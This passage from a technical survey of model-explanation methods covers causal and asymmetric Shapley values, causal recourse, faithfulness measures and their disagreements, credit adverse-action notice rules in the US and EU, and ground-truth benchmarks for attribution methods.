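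Heskes and colleagues found a similar contrast in a real tree ensemble, which predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each of two days, one in October and one in December 2012, when the temperature was about 13°C. Marginal SHAP explained both days in nearly the same way, while the causal values explained them differently. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation more natural, but leave it to future studies to test whether users agree.

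Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, use causal knowledge differently, by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. On the December day, the season must come first, so it gets −2,000 and temperature gets +1,600. In the model that uses only x₁, if x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ gets the full 0.5 and x₁ gets nothing. Heskes and colleagues think this emphasis on the root cause may suit events with a clear order in time.

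Asymmetric values also deal with some redundant features. If belonging to the favoured group causes club membership, membership gets zero. If all permitted orders count equally, the other features do not get back exactly their original values, although Kumar and colleagues write that they do. Income still gets 0.417 and the group 0.333, because the group comes before income in two of the three permitted orders.

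Rozenfeld gets the asymmetric values for the bent model without conditional averages. The method calculates SHAP separately for positive and negative cases, then credits the difference between the two averages to whichever feature is the cause. Applied to French motor insurance, it compares drivers with others of the same age, so it rarely has to score an 18-year-old with the claims record of a careful 50-year-old. Ordinary SHAP had found that being between 30 and 40 lowered the predicted number of claims, but this effect largely disappeared with the new method.

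Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If x₂ causes x₁, the full 0.5 passes along the arrow from x₂ to x₁ and then the one from x₁ to the score. A reader can see which feature the model used and where its value came from. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also intervenes on the arrows instead of on whole features.

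### Explaining the score or the outcome

Causal Shapley values still explain a model's score, which may depend on features that don't influence the outcome the model predicts. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which X causes M, M causes Y, and a model estimates M as the average of X and Y. Such a model might estimate infection (M) from exposure (X) and fever (Y). When all three equal 1, conditional SHAP gives about 0.31 to X and 0.19 to Y, while causal Shapley values give 0.375 and 0.125. Causal Shapley values give Y less credit than conditional SHAP does because setting Y would not change X, but they still give it some because the model uses Y.

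In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) want to remove credit that would mislead someone studying the outcome. They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Her glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate she ate, plus 40 if she has diabetes, plus noise. They assume that 15% of patients have diabetes. A reading of 125 after 20 units of carbohydrate implies a 96% chance of diabetes, but the same reading after 100 units implies a chance below 0.01%, because the breakfast explains the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative value, as if eating it had protected her from diabetes.

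The association between breakfast and diabetes appears only once the glucose reading is known. Diabetes and breakfast both affect glucose, so among people with the same reading, those who ate less are more likely to be ill. Statisticians call this collider bias. When Martin and Haufe measure a feature's importance, they avoid this bias by setting the other features instead of observing them. Setting the glucose level breaks its link with both causes, so breakfast gets a value of zero.

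The zero for breakfast is correct about diabetes but wrong about an accurate diagnostic model, which does and should lower its estimate after a large breakfast. A developer who relied on the zero might conclude that the model ignores breakfast.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make the same trade-off in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. They describe their method, like causal Shapley values and conditional SHAP, as true to the data rather than to the model, and do not recommend it for debugging. It resembles Integrated Gradients, but it gives part of each feature's credit to the features that cause it. It is practical for thousands of features, where causal Shapley values are too slow.

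Michiels and colleagues tested several methods on synthetic data for which they could calculate the true effect of setting each feature. Among features with no causes of their own, their method ranked the effects almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values did nearly as well. Integrated Gradients and conditional SHAP did much worse. The two causal methods had an advantage because they used the exact equations that generated the data. The benchmark also measures effects in the world, which Integrated Gradients does not try to estimate, so its low score does not mean it misdescribed the model.

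The gap between conditional SHAP values and the causal values depends on the causal graph. In an example in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), conditional SHAP came closer to the causal values than marginal SHAP did, because half the sets of features had the same v under the conditional and causal definitions. Its values still differed significantly from the causal ones, and the paper concludes that both marginal and conditional SHAP misrepresent the process that generated the data.

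### Recourse as an intervention

A counterfactual explanation also changes some inputs and holds the rest fixed, which a person often cannot do. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposes searching for actions instead of nearby inputs, and calculating how each action would affect the other features.

In their example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her balance is at least $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives $200,000. Counterfactual explanations would tell her that she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U covers everything else. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

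1. Work out U from her present situation. It is $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set her salary to the new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate her balance with the same U. It is 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The counterfactual explanation asked for $25,000.

A recommended change can also have side effects that outweigh its benefit. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers choosing a site for a rice paddy, where each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C. Suppose the model adds 2 points to the predicted yield for every 100 metres of altitude and 3 points for every degree of temperature. A counterfactual explanation may suggest moving 200 metres higher to gain 4 points, but the site would be 2°C colder, which would take away 6 points and leave the farmers 2 points worse off.

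Karimi and colleagues proved that acting on a counterfactual generally produces the feature values it specifies only if the changed features do not affect any others. Using German credit data, they also compared the effort required by counterfactual and causal advice. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated a bad risk, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 refused applicants, counterfactual advice required on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. The researchers calculated effort with a simple formula and treated causal equations fitted to the data as true, so these figures do not show how the advice would work for real borrowers.

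The method distinguishes features that people can change directly from features, such as a credit score, that change only when other features do. It also allows for actions that add to a feature without replacing its usual causes, as when someone borrows money from her family while still saving from her salary. Like most recourse methods, though, it is designed only to change the decision, whether or not the applicant becomes better able to repay.

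### Necessity and sufficiency on a causal model

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, combine causal models with the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. Their system, LEWIS, takes its name from the philosopher David Lewis. For two values of a feature, x and a less favourable x′, it estimates

sufficiency = P(approved if the feature were x, given that it is x′ and the applicant was refused)

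necessity = P(refused if the feature were x′, given that it is x and the applicant was approved)

Watson and colleagues' probabilities describe how often a condition and an outcome occur together, while those from LEWIS describe what would have happened to the same people if a feature had been different. For one refused applicant, LEWIS estimated a 28% probability of approval if the purpose of her loan had been furniture. For an approved applicant, it estimated a 53% probability of refusal if his credit history had been worse.

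Suppose the bank approves 40 of 100 applicants with low savings and 70 of 100 otherwise similar applicants with high savings. If higher savings never count against anyone, the 40 would still get their loans with high savings, and so would 30 of the 60 refused applicants. The sufficiency of high savings is therefore 30/60 = 50%, and the necessity is 30/70 = 43%. Without that assumption, which Galhotra and colleagues call monotonicity, the sufficiency could be anything from 50% to 100%, and records of past decisions cannot determine where in that range it falls. At the upper extreme, all 60 refused applicants would get loans if they had high savings, but 30 of the other 40 would lose theirs.

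LEWIS works from such records, so it does not need access to the model. A bank with access can rerun an application with higher savings and get a definite answer, but only if higher savings would not change anything else in the application.

LEWIS can also measure the influence of variables that are not inputs to the model. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop whose prices depended on how close customers lived to rival stores. The pricing program did not use income, but poorer customers tended to live further from competitors and paid more. An explanation limited to the inputs would show the effect of distance but not the effect on poorer customers.

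In a test on synthetic credit data, age and sex affected the score only through the applicant's savings and account status. SHAP gave them values close to zero, while LEWIS's estimates were close to the true scores. Galhotra and colleagues count this against SHAP, but a value near zero is correct for marginal SHAP, which measures only direct effects. The test therefore shows that the two methods measure different things. LEWIS's scores also stayed within 5% of the true values when up to a quarter of the relevant cases violated its monotonicity assumption.

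### When the causal graph is wrong

All these methods need causal knowledge from outside the model. Causal Shapley values need at least a partial order of the features, and users of *shapr* (2025), a software package that calculates them, must also state which groups of features have a hidden common cause. Causal recourse needs more, namely the equations that determine how much one feature changes another. Karimi and colleagues admit that the true causal model is rarely known. They add that ordinary counterfactual advice also depends on a causal assumption, that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged.

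The three causal stories about x₁ and x₂ produce the same data, so we cannot tell from data alone which row of the table is right. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers the graph from statistical patterns, which can identify some arrows when there are more than two features. One of its tests used SHAP values for a reduced set of features as the correct answer, so the result partly measures agreement with SHAP.

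Michiels and colleagues tested how errors in the graph affect their method. In a simulation of how genes switch one another on and off, they altered a share of the arrows among the genes that drove the process and checked how well the method still found the main regulators. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
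|---|---|---|---|
| Added false arrows | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Removed true arrows | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed true arrows | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

False arrows did little harm, probably because the method estimates each arrow's strength from data and the estimates for false arrows are close to zero. Reversing an arrow did much more harm than omitting it. An analyst who is unsure about the direction of an effect may therefore do better to leave the arrow out, at least with this method.

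Asymmetric Shapley values can be more fragile than causal ones. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is present. By symmetry, each feature gets 0.25 when the output is 1. If the analyst adds an arrow from the first feature to the second, even though the first has no effect on the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 0.5, while the causal values stay the same. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which also restricts the order of the features, found that most single changes to a graph of census data barely affected the attributions, but removing critical arrows had a larger effect.

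Recourse advice based on a causal graph with the right arrows can still be bad if the strengths of the effects are wrong. Suppose the applicant who needs a total of $225,000 gets the recommended $10,000 raise but saves only 10% of it instead of the assumed 30%. Her balance rises to $26,000, her total is $215,000, and the bank refuses her again. The $25,000 raise in the ordinary counterfactual was more than she needed, but it would have worked even if she saved none of it.

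## How faithfulness is measured, and why the measures disagree

Researchers can check an explanation of a three-feature model by hand, but a lender's model may have hundreds of features, so they use numerical measures of faithfulness. Most of these involve altering either the features listed as important in an explanation or the remaining ones, and seeing how the model's score changes. Different measures often rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

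### The main measures

In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for a case x, where a higher score supports the output being explained, such as a refusal. The symbol φ is a list of attributions, and R is a set of features that an explanation marks as important, often the few with the highest attributions.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests whether attributions predict changes in the score. The analyst subtracts a random change I from the case, uses the attributions to predict how far the score will fall, and squares the error:

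infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

Here φ·I is the sum over all features of each attribution times the change in its feature. Lower results are better. The formula treats attributions as rates, so an analyst testing SHAP values for features such as income must first divide each one by the feature's distance from its reference value.

Faithfulness correlation makes a weaker demand. The analyst repeatedly picks a random set S of n features, replaces them with reference values, and correlates the fall in the score with the sum of their attributions:

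faithfulness correlation = corr( s(x) − s(x without S), Σ φⱼ for j in S )

The correlation measures only whether larger sums go with larger falls, so doubling every attribution would not affect it, but would usually change the infidelity.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures in 2020 for explanations that select words from a text:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

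High comprehensiveness means that the score depended on the selected words. Low sufficiency means that those words produce nearly the same score by themselves, which is a much weaker condition than the guarantee that a sufficient set must provide. Researchers often average both measures over several sizes of R, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) uses random noise instead of deletion:

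PGI = E|s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is x with noise added to the k highest-ranked features

Its counterpart, PGU, adds noise to all the unimportant features instead. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Neither measure records whether the score rises or falls, so they test which features matter but not the direction of their effects.

### Two explanations of one score

Suppose a lender's model starts from a default risk of 2%. It adds 10 percentage points if the applicant has a missed payment, a debt in collection, or both, and another 8 points if she also has a short credit history. The reference applicant has none of these problems, and an applicant with all three has a risk of 20%.

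One explanation gives SHAP values of 6.3 points each for the missed payment and the debt in collection, and 5.3 for the short history. Another gives how far the risk would fall if only one feature changed, which is 8 points for the short history and 0 for each of the other two.

| Measure | SHAP values | One-at-a-time effects | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, changing one feature | 29.1 | 0 | One-at-a-time |
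| Infidelity, changing all three | 0 | 100 | SHAP |
| Correlation, replacing one feature | −1 | +1 | One-at-a-time |
| Correlation, replacing two features | +1 | −1 | SHAP |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | 0 | 8 | One-at-a-time |
| Sufficiency of the top feature | 8 | 18 | SHAP |

The missed payment has the joint highest SHAP value. Removing it alone doesn't change the risk, because the debt in collection still adds 10 points, so its comprehensiveness is 0. The missed payment by itself produces a risk of 12%, which is 8 points below the full score. The short history is the top feature in the other explanation. Removing it lowers the risk by 8 points, but by itself it leaves the risk at 2%.

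The correlation for the SHAP values changes from −1 to +1 when the analyst replaces two features at a time instead of one. The missed payment and the debt in collection have the largest sum of SHAP values of any pair, and removing both lowers the risk by 18 points. Removing any other pair lowers it by 8 points.

Both explanations are correct. The one-at-a-time effects predict what a single correction would do, and the SHAP values divide up the whole 18-point gap. Shanklin and colleagues built a four-feature model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first, even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

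### What "be faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in a common form with three parts:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the analyst runs the model.
- The assessment is the rule for deciding how well the model's response to each altered input fits the explanation.
- The aggregation combines these assessments into one number, usually by averaging them.

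Infidelity compares the case with randomly changed versions of it and averages the squared error of the prediction across them. The two infidelity rows in the table differ only in which changed versions they use. Comprehensiveness removes the selected features, while sufficiency removes everything else. A large drop in the model's output is favourable for comprehensiveness but unfavourable for sufficiency.

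An attribution list can be read as several different claims about the model, so requiring an explanation to be accurate about the model does not determine any of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a measure that suits the explanation's use instead of looking for a single correct one.

Shanklin and colleagues reject two other possible reasons for the disagreement among these eight measures. The first is that people might mean different things by faithfulness, as they do by fairness. But all eight measures use the model's scores as their standard of accuracy. The second is that the measures might be imperfect instruments for the same quantity. But each defines a different quantity, so more precise measurement would not make them agree.

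The shared standard comes partly from their framework, which admits only measures based on the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal steps would reject that standard, and no choice of comparisons would settle the dispute.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Like marginal SHAP, these measures can run the model on impossible records, such as a $28,000 loan with the instalments of a $5,000 one. If the score then changes, the reason might be that the model relies on the altered feature, or only that its output is unpredictable for such records.

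Changing related features together removes this contradiction. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, treat a borrower's credit limit, balance and utilisation (the share of the available credit in use) as a single block. The block's attribution cannot show which of the three caused the problem. Combinations of different blocks may also still be implausible.

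Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 as another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. The researcher removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test case, trains a new model on the altered data, and records how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on inputs without those features, a fall in accuracy is more likely to mean that the features carried useful information.

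However, the result describes the new model instead of the one that made the decision. If a dataset contains two identical columns and the original model uses only one, an explanation that names that column is correct. Once that column is removed, the retrained model can use the copy and be just as accurate, so the column would appear unimportant. ROAR is therefore better at showing which features carry information about the outcome than at checking why an existing model refused someone. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their framework because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

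### Counterfactual importance against SHAP and LIME

*CID*, the 2025 method that derives importance scores from counterfactuals, did well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For each case, it generates 50 altered inputs that change the model's decision and 50 that do not. It then estimates how each feature's values are distributed in the two groups, p and q, and calculates

importance = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

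This is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

The experiments used a logistic regression for diabetes and a random forest for heart disease. The researchers removed a feature by replacing it with its mean. The table shows the results with their reported margins of error.

| Method | Diabetes: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Diabetes: sufficiency (lower is better) | Heart: comprehensiveness | Heart: sufficiency |
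|---|---|---|---|---|
| CID | 0.54 ± 0.26 | −0.13 ± 0.14 | 1.80 ± 0.10 | 2.21 ± 0.14 |
| DiCE | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.39 ± 0.28 | 1.24 ± 0.08 | 2.72 ± 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 1.37 ± 0.07 | 2.70 ± 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.13 ± 0.13 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 1.82 ± 0.08 | 2.27 ± 0.13 |

CID had the best results on the diabetes data and roughly tied with LIME on the heart disease data. On the heart disease data, CID shared only 33% of its top four features with SHAP, while SHAP and LIME shared 69%.

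The heart figures cannot be the average change in probability that the paper's formula describes, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. They may be sums, in which case the methods would rank in the same order.

The diabetes result is harder to interpret. In a logistic regression, a feature's SHAP value on the log-odds scale is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is moved to its mean. Removing features from the most positive SHAP value to the most negative therefore gives the highest comprehensiveness that any ranking can achieve. CID scored about four times as high as SHAP, so the researchers cannot have ranked the features this way. They may have ranked them by absolute SHAP value, as they did when comparing the top-four lists, which would mix features that supported the prediction with features that counted against it. The result is therefore evidence only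 against the way the SHAP values were used, not against the values themselves.

### Tests based on small shifts

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) borrowed a technique for testing software whose correct output is unknown. The tester checks whether different outputs relate to each other as they should. Here, the relations connect a feature's attribution with the effect of shifting that feature by a fixed amount.

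They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and another 85 to predict the quality of red wines. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine, and explained up to 50 cases per dataset with SHAP and LIME. The table shows how often each relation failed.

| Expected relation | Housing: SHAP | Housing: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
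|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature has more effect than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Shifting a low-ranked feature has little effect on the prediction or explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
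| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both methods gave information about which features the models were sensitive to. The correlation between the size of the attributions and the effect of the shifts was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing, and about 0.3 for both on wine. Random attributions would have an average correlation of zero. But a feature with twice the attribution of another often did not have twice the effect.

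Spieker and colleagues say that a violation is not necessarily an error in the explanation. SHAP can't avoid some violations, because even in a linear model a feature's SHAP value depends on how far the feature is from its average, but the effect of shifting the feature by a fixed amount does not. Correct SHAP values therefore violate the last relation whenever the top two features are at sufficiently different distances from their averages. LIME's calculation is closer to what these tests measure, and LIME did at least as well as SHAP in all but one comparison.

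### Measures that resemble the method

A faithfulness measure favours explanation methods whose calculations resemble its own. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time and uses the change in the model's score as that feature's attribution. One of the paper's measures, the faithfulness estimate, also alters features and checks whether the changes in the score match the attributions. If both replace single features with the same values, ablation gets a perfect result by construction.

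SHAP can have the same advantage because KernelSHAP's regression minimises a weighted squared error. If an analyst measured infidelity with the same sets, weights and reference values, no complete attributions could have lower infidelity than exact SHAP values.

A good score on such a measure confirms that a program did its calculation correctly, which is worth checking when the program relies on sampling. It does not show that the calculation answers the user's question. Pereira and colleagues also found that the quality of explanations seemed to depend mainly on the dataset, so a method that does well on one dataset may not do well on another.

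### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the choice of measure also matters legally, because lenders must give accurate reasons when they refuse credit. Congress created this duty in 1976 because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and because it wanted applicants to learn something useful. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history that mentions short residence in the area, a recent change of job and overextended finances as reasons an applicant would benefit from knowing.

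Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, a lender that uses a credit scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB does not require a fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help. A 2026 rule narrowed other parts of the regulation, including the test for policies with discriminatory effects, but left the duty to give reasons in place.

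To select the reasons, lenders may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. They may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. These methods suit a traditional scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor. In a model with interactions, a factor has no score of its own until someone decides how to divide the joint effects.

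### The Wells Fargo proposal

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo compare a refused applicant with a single approved profile. They use Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds among the applicant's features, and the largest contributions become the reasons for the refusal. The bank later applied for a patent.

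The test used simulated credit card data, a neural network and a cutoff of 25%. One refused applicant had a default probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the approved profile, a gap of 3.24 in log-odds. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59% of the gap and recent credit inquiries for 36%, so these would be the two reasons for the refusal.

Nair and colleagues group related features before dividing the gap. Without grouping, the two largest contributions for another applicant came from the number of overdue accounts and the amount overdue, so a two-reason notice would have described the same problem twice. With grouping, overdue debts accounted for 76% of the gap and credit history for 30%, and a small negative contribution from balances brought the total to 100%.

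Shanklin and colleagues object to the approved profile used in this illustration, although the method allows other profiles. Its 1.6% risk is far lower than the bank requires. An applicant wants to know why she fell short of approval, so the researchers recommend comparing her with someone close to the cutoff, as in the regulation's first example.

Even that leaves considerable freedom. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo proposal, and Burakov simulated five sets of credit records and explained 400 refusals from each. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for similarity to the applicant. For 32% of applicants, switching between these groups changed the leading reason for refusal. Replacing the fitted model with the true default risks changed it for only about 7%.

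One applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with the random group, overdue debts contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, and credit card use contributed −0.07. Compared with the similar group, credit card use contributed 1.14 and overdue debts 0.61. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, but they used an average of 27% of their credit, compared with 53% in the random group. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the contributions changed so much between the two comparisons. Both groups consist of people who narrowly passed, so the regulation's wording does not clearly favour either list.

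### When a notice leaves out the most useful reason

Interactions cause a separate problem, which Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Overdue debts add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. SHAP splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and utilisation get 2 each. A notice that gives only two reasons will therefore list overdue debts and inquiries.

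But correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Even if the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

A lender could instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. This fails in the opposite case, where a problem with either the history or the utilisation is enough to trigger the whole penalty. Suppose an applicant with both problems gets a penalty of 4, while overdue debts now add 1.5 and inquiries add 1. Correcting only the history or only the utilisation leaves the penalty in place, so both factors seem irrelevant.

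| Factor | Both needed: SHAP | Both needed: correcting it alone | Either enough: SHAP | Either enough: correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Overdue debts | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the second case, the notice based on SHAP lists the two factors responsible for most of the excess risk, but the notice based on single corrections omits both. Listing all four factors would avoid the omission in either case, but real models often have more factors than a notice can usefully list.

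A search for counterfactual explanations handles both cases because it tests combinations of factors. Suppose the applicant is 3.5 above the cutoff in log-odds. In the first case, the search finds that correcting the history alone, the utilisation alone, or the overdue debts and inquiries together would be enough. In the second case, she must correct both the history and the utilisation. But these answers depend on the cutoff, and a lender with many counterfactual explanations still has to decide which factors count as principal reasons.

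Measuring faithfulness does not settle which notice is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices of the same length, those listing the features with the largest SHAP values also have the highest faithfulness correlation if the comparisons use the Shapley weights. A bank could therefore truthfully report that its notices get the highest possible score on that measure, even if they omit the clerical error. The regulation does not specify how to treat joint effects, so the bank would still have to justify its treatment of them by the purposes of the notice.

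### Comparing commercial tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) tests the kind of explanation software that many lenders buy instead of writing their own. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation, conducted the study with two Stanford professors, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. FinRegLab built a range of lending models and ran tools from seven companies and several open-source tools on them. The researchers checked whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same questions about the same model. According to a shorter paper with the same title, the open-source tools included SHAP, and the criteria were fidelity, consistency and usability.

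Fidelity and consistency need separate tests because two tools can both describe the model correctly and still disagree, for example if they use different reference applicants. Tools may also agree because they calculate Shapley values with the same reference applicants, and that agreement would not show that their reasons are the most useful ones.

### The European requirement

European law requires more than a list of factors. In the Austrian case about the €10-a-month phone contract, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied in practice but need not disclose its algorithm. If the company invokes business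 secrecy, it may still have to give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

A US notice that lists only "length of residence" would probably not meet this standard, because the applicant could not tell from it how the assessment worked. The ruling does not prescribe a method of explanation or a measure of faithfulness. But the Court suggested that companies could tell people how much different data would have changed the result, and SHAP values often cannot provide that information.

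## Tests on models whose workings are known

Faithfulness measures take an existing model and judge an explanation by how the model's score changes when the inputs are altered. Researchers can also build or change a model, or generate its data, so that they know the right answer independently of the explanation method. They then check whether the method finds this answer, called the ground truth.

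### Ways to know the answer in advance

The most direct way to know how a model works is to write it by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks so that each network does one known thing. In one network, some features cancel others, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. Other networks follow logical rules such as AND and OR. Tests like these are good at catching faulty software, and the *XAI-Units* tests revealed a discrepancy in how a popular library implements attribution.

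However, knowing a model's formula does not determine what its attributions should be. Another of these tests concerns features that matter when they are zero, such as heart rate. Lee and colleagues want a method to give such a feature a non-zero attribution when its value is zero. SHAP does so if the reference value is a normal heart rate, but not if the reference value is also zero.

A researcher can also take a model that people can read, such as a list of rules, and treat it as opaque. This can test explanation methods that need only inputs and outputs, but not those that examine a trained network's internals.

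Researchers can also remove a feature and retrain the model. The new model cannot use that feature, so any explanation that credits it is wrong, but the test does not show which of the remaining features matter. In a planting test, researchers instead train a model to rely on something specific, confirm that the model learned it, and then check whether the explanations reveal it.

Many benchmarks generate data from a known formula and train an ordinary model on them. The formula shows what a good model could use, but not what the trained model actually uses. Intervening on a model's internals, by contrast, shows what a particular change does to a real model, even if nobody knows what the data depend on.

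In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) generate images, tables and time series whose parts they can remove cleanly. They define a part's true importance as the fall in the model's score when they remove it, and report significant limitations in nine widely used methods. But this definition favours methods that measure the effect of removing one part at a time. In the earlier lending model with a missed payment and a debt in collection, removing the missed payment alone does not change the score, so its correct SHAP value of 6.3 points would count as an error.

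### What the data depend on and what the model uses

If defaults in an artificial dataset depend only on income and debt, a model trained on it may still pick up a chance pattern in postcodes. An explanation that mentions postcodes would then describe the model correctly, even though defaults don't depend on them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues aim for ground truth about the model, and criticise earlier benchmarks for tabular data that took their ground truth from the data alone.

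Even a perfect model can use a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, who work with Stefan Haufe in Berlin, use an example with two features. Let z be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one. One sensor measures illness plus noise, and the other measures only the noise:

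x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = noise

The second sensor is useless by itself, because the noise is the same for ill and healthy patients. But x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so the best model gives x₂ a weight of −1.

Take an ill patient with a noise level of 2, so that x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the score is 1. If half of all patients are ill and the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the methods give these results:

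| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Change needed to reach the threshold of 0 (shortest straight line) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Covariance with the score | 1 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP assigns importance to x₂ because the first reading alone leaves some doubt about the diagnosis, and the second removes it. Only the covariance, which Haufe and colleagues recommended for linear models in 2014, gives x₂ a score of zero.

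Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, so they count every non-zero result for x₂ against the method. But the −2 correctly describes the model, and the zero could lead an engineer to unplug a sensor that the model depends on. The large breakfast in the earlier diabetes example is also a suppressor.

Suppressors also complicate audits. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that a model may use a protected attribute only to remove its influence from another feature. For example, if a written test understates the ability of non-native speakers, a hiring model might use native language to correct the test score. A large attribution for language would not show that the model penalizes non-native speakers, but it would show that the model treats two people with the same test score differently, which an auditor may need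 to know. Counterfactual explanations have a related weakness, since they can include changes to a suppressor that has no effect on the real outcome. Raising the noise reading by 0.5, for instance, helps to change the model's diagnosis without changing the patient's condition.

### A benchmark with known formulas

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares five attribution methods on artificial tabular data. Katakam, the sole author, works at the US credit company Credit Karma and also proposes one of the five methods.

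Each dataset has 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. A formula calculates a score for each class, Katakam adds some random noise, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The scores are:

- Linear: three weighted sums of the same five features
- Sparse: sin(x₀) + x₁², x₂x₃ + x₄, and cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃²
- Interaction: x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅, and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄

The other 14 or 15 features have no effect on the label. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and explained its predictions for 1,000 test cases, leaving out the 8% to 16% that it got wrong.

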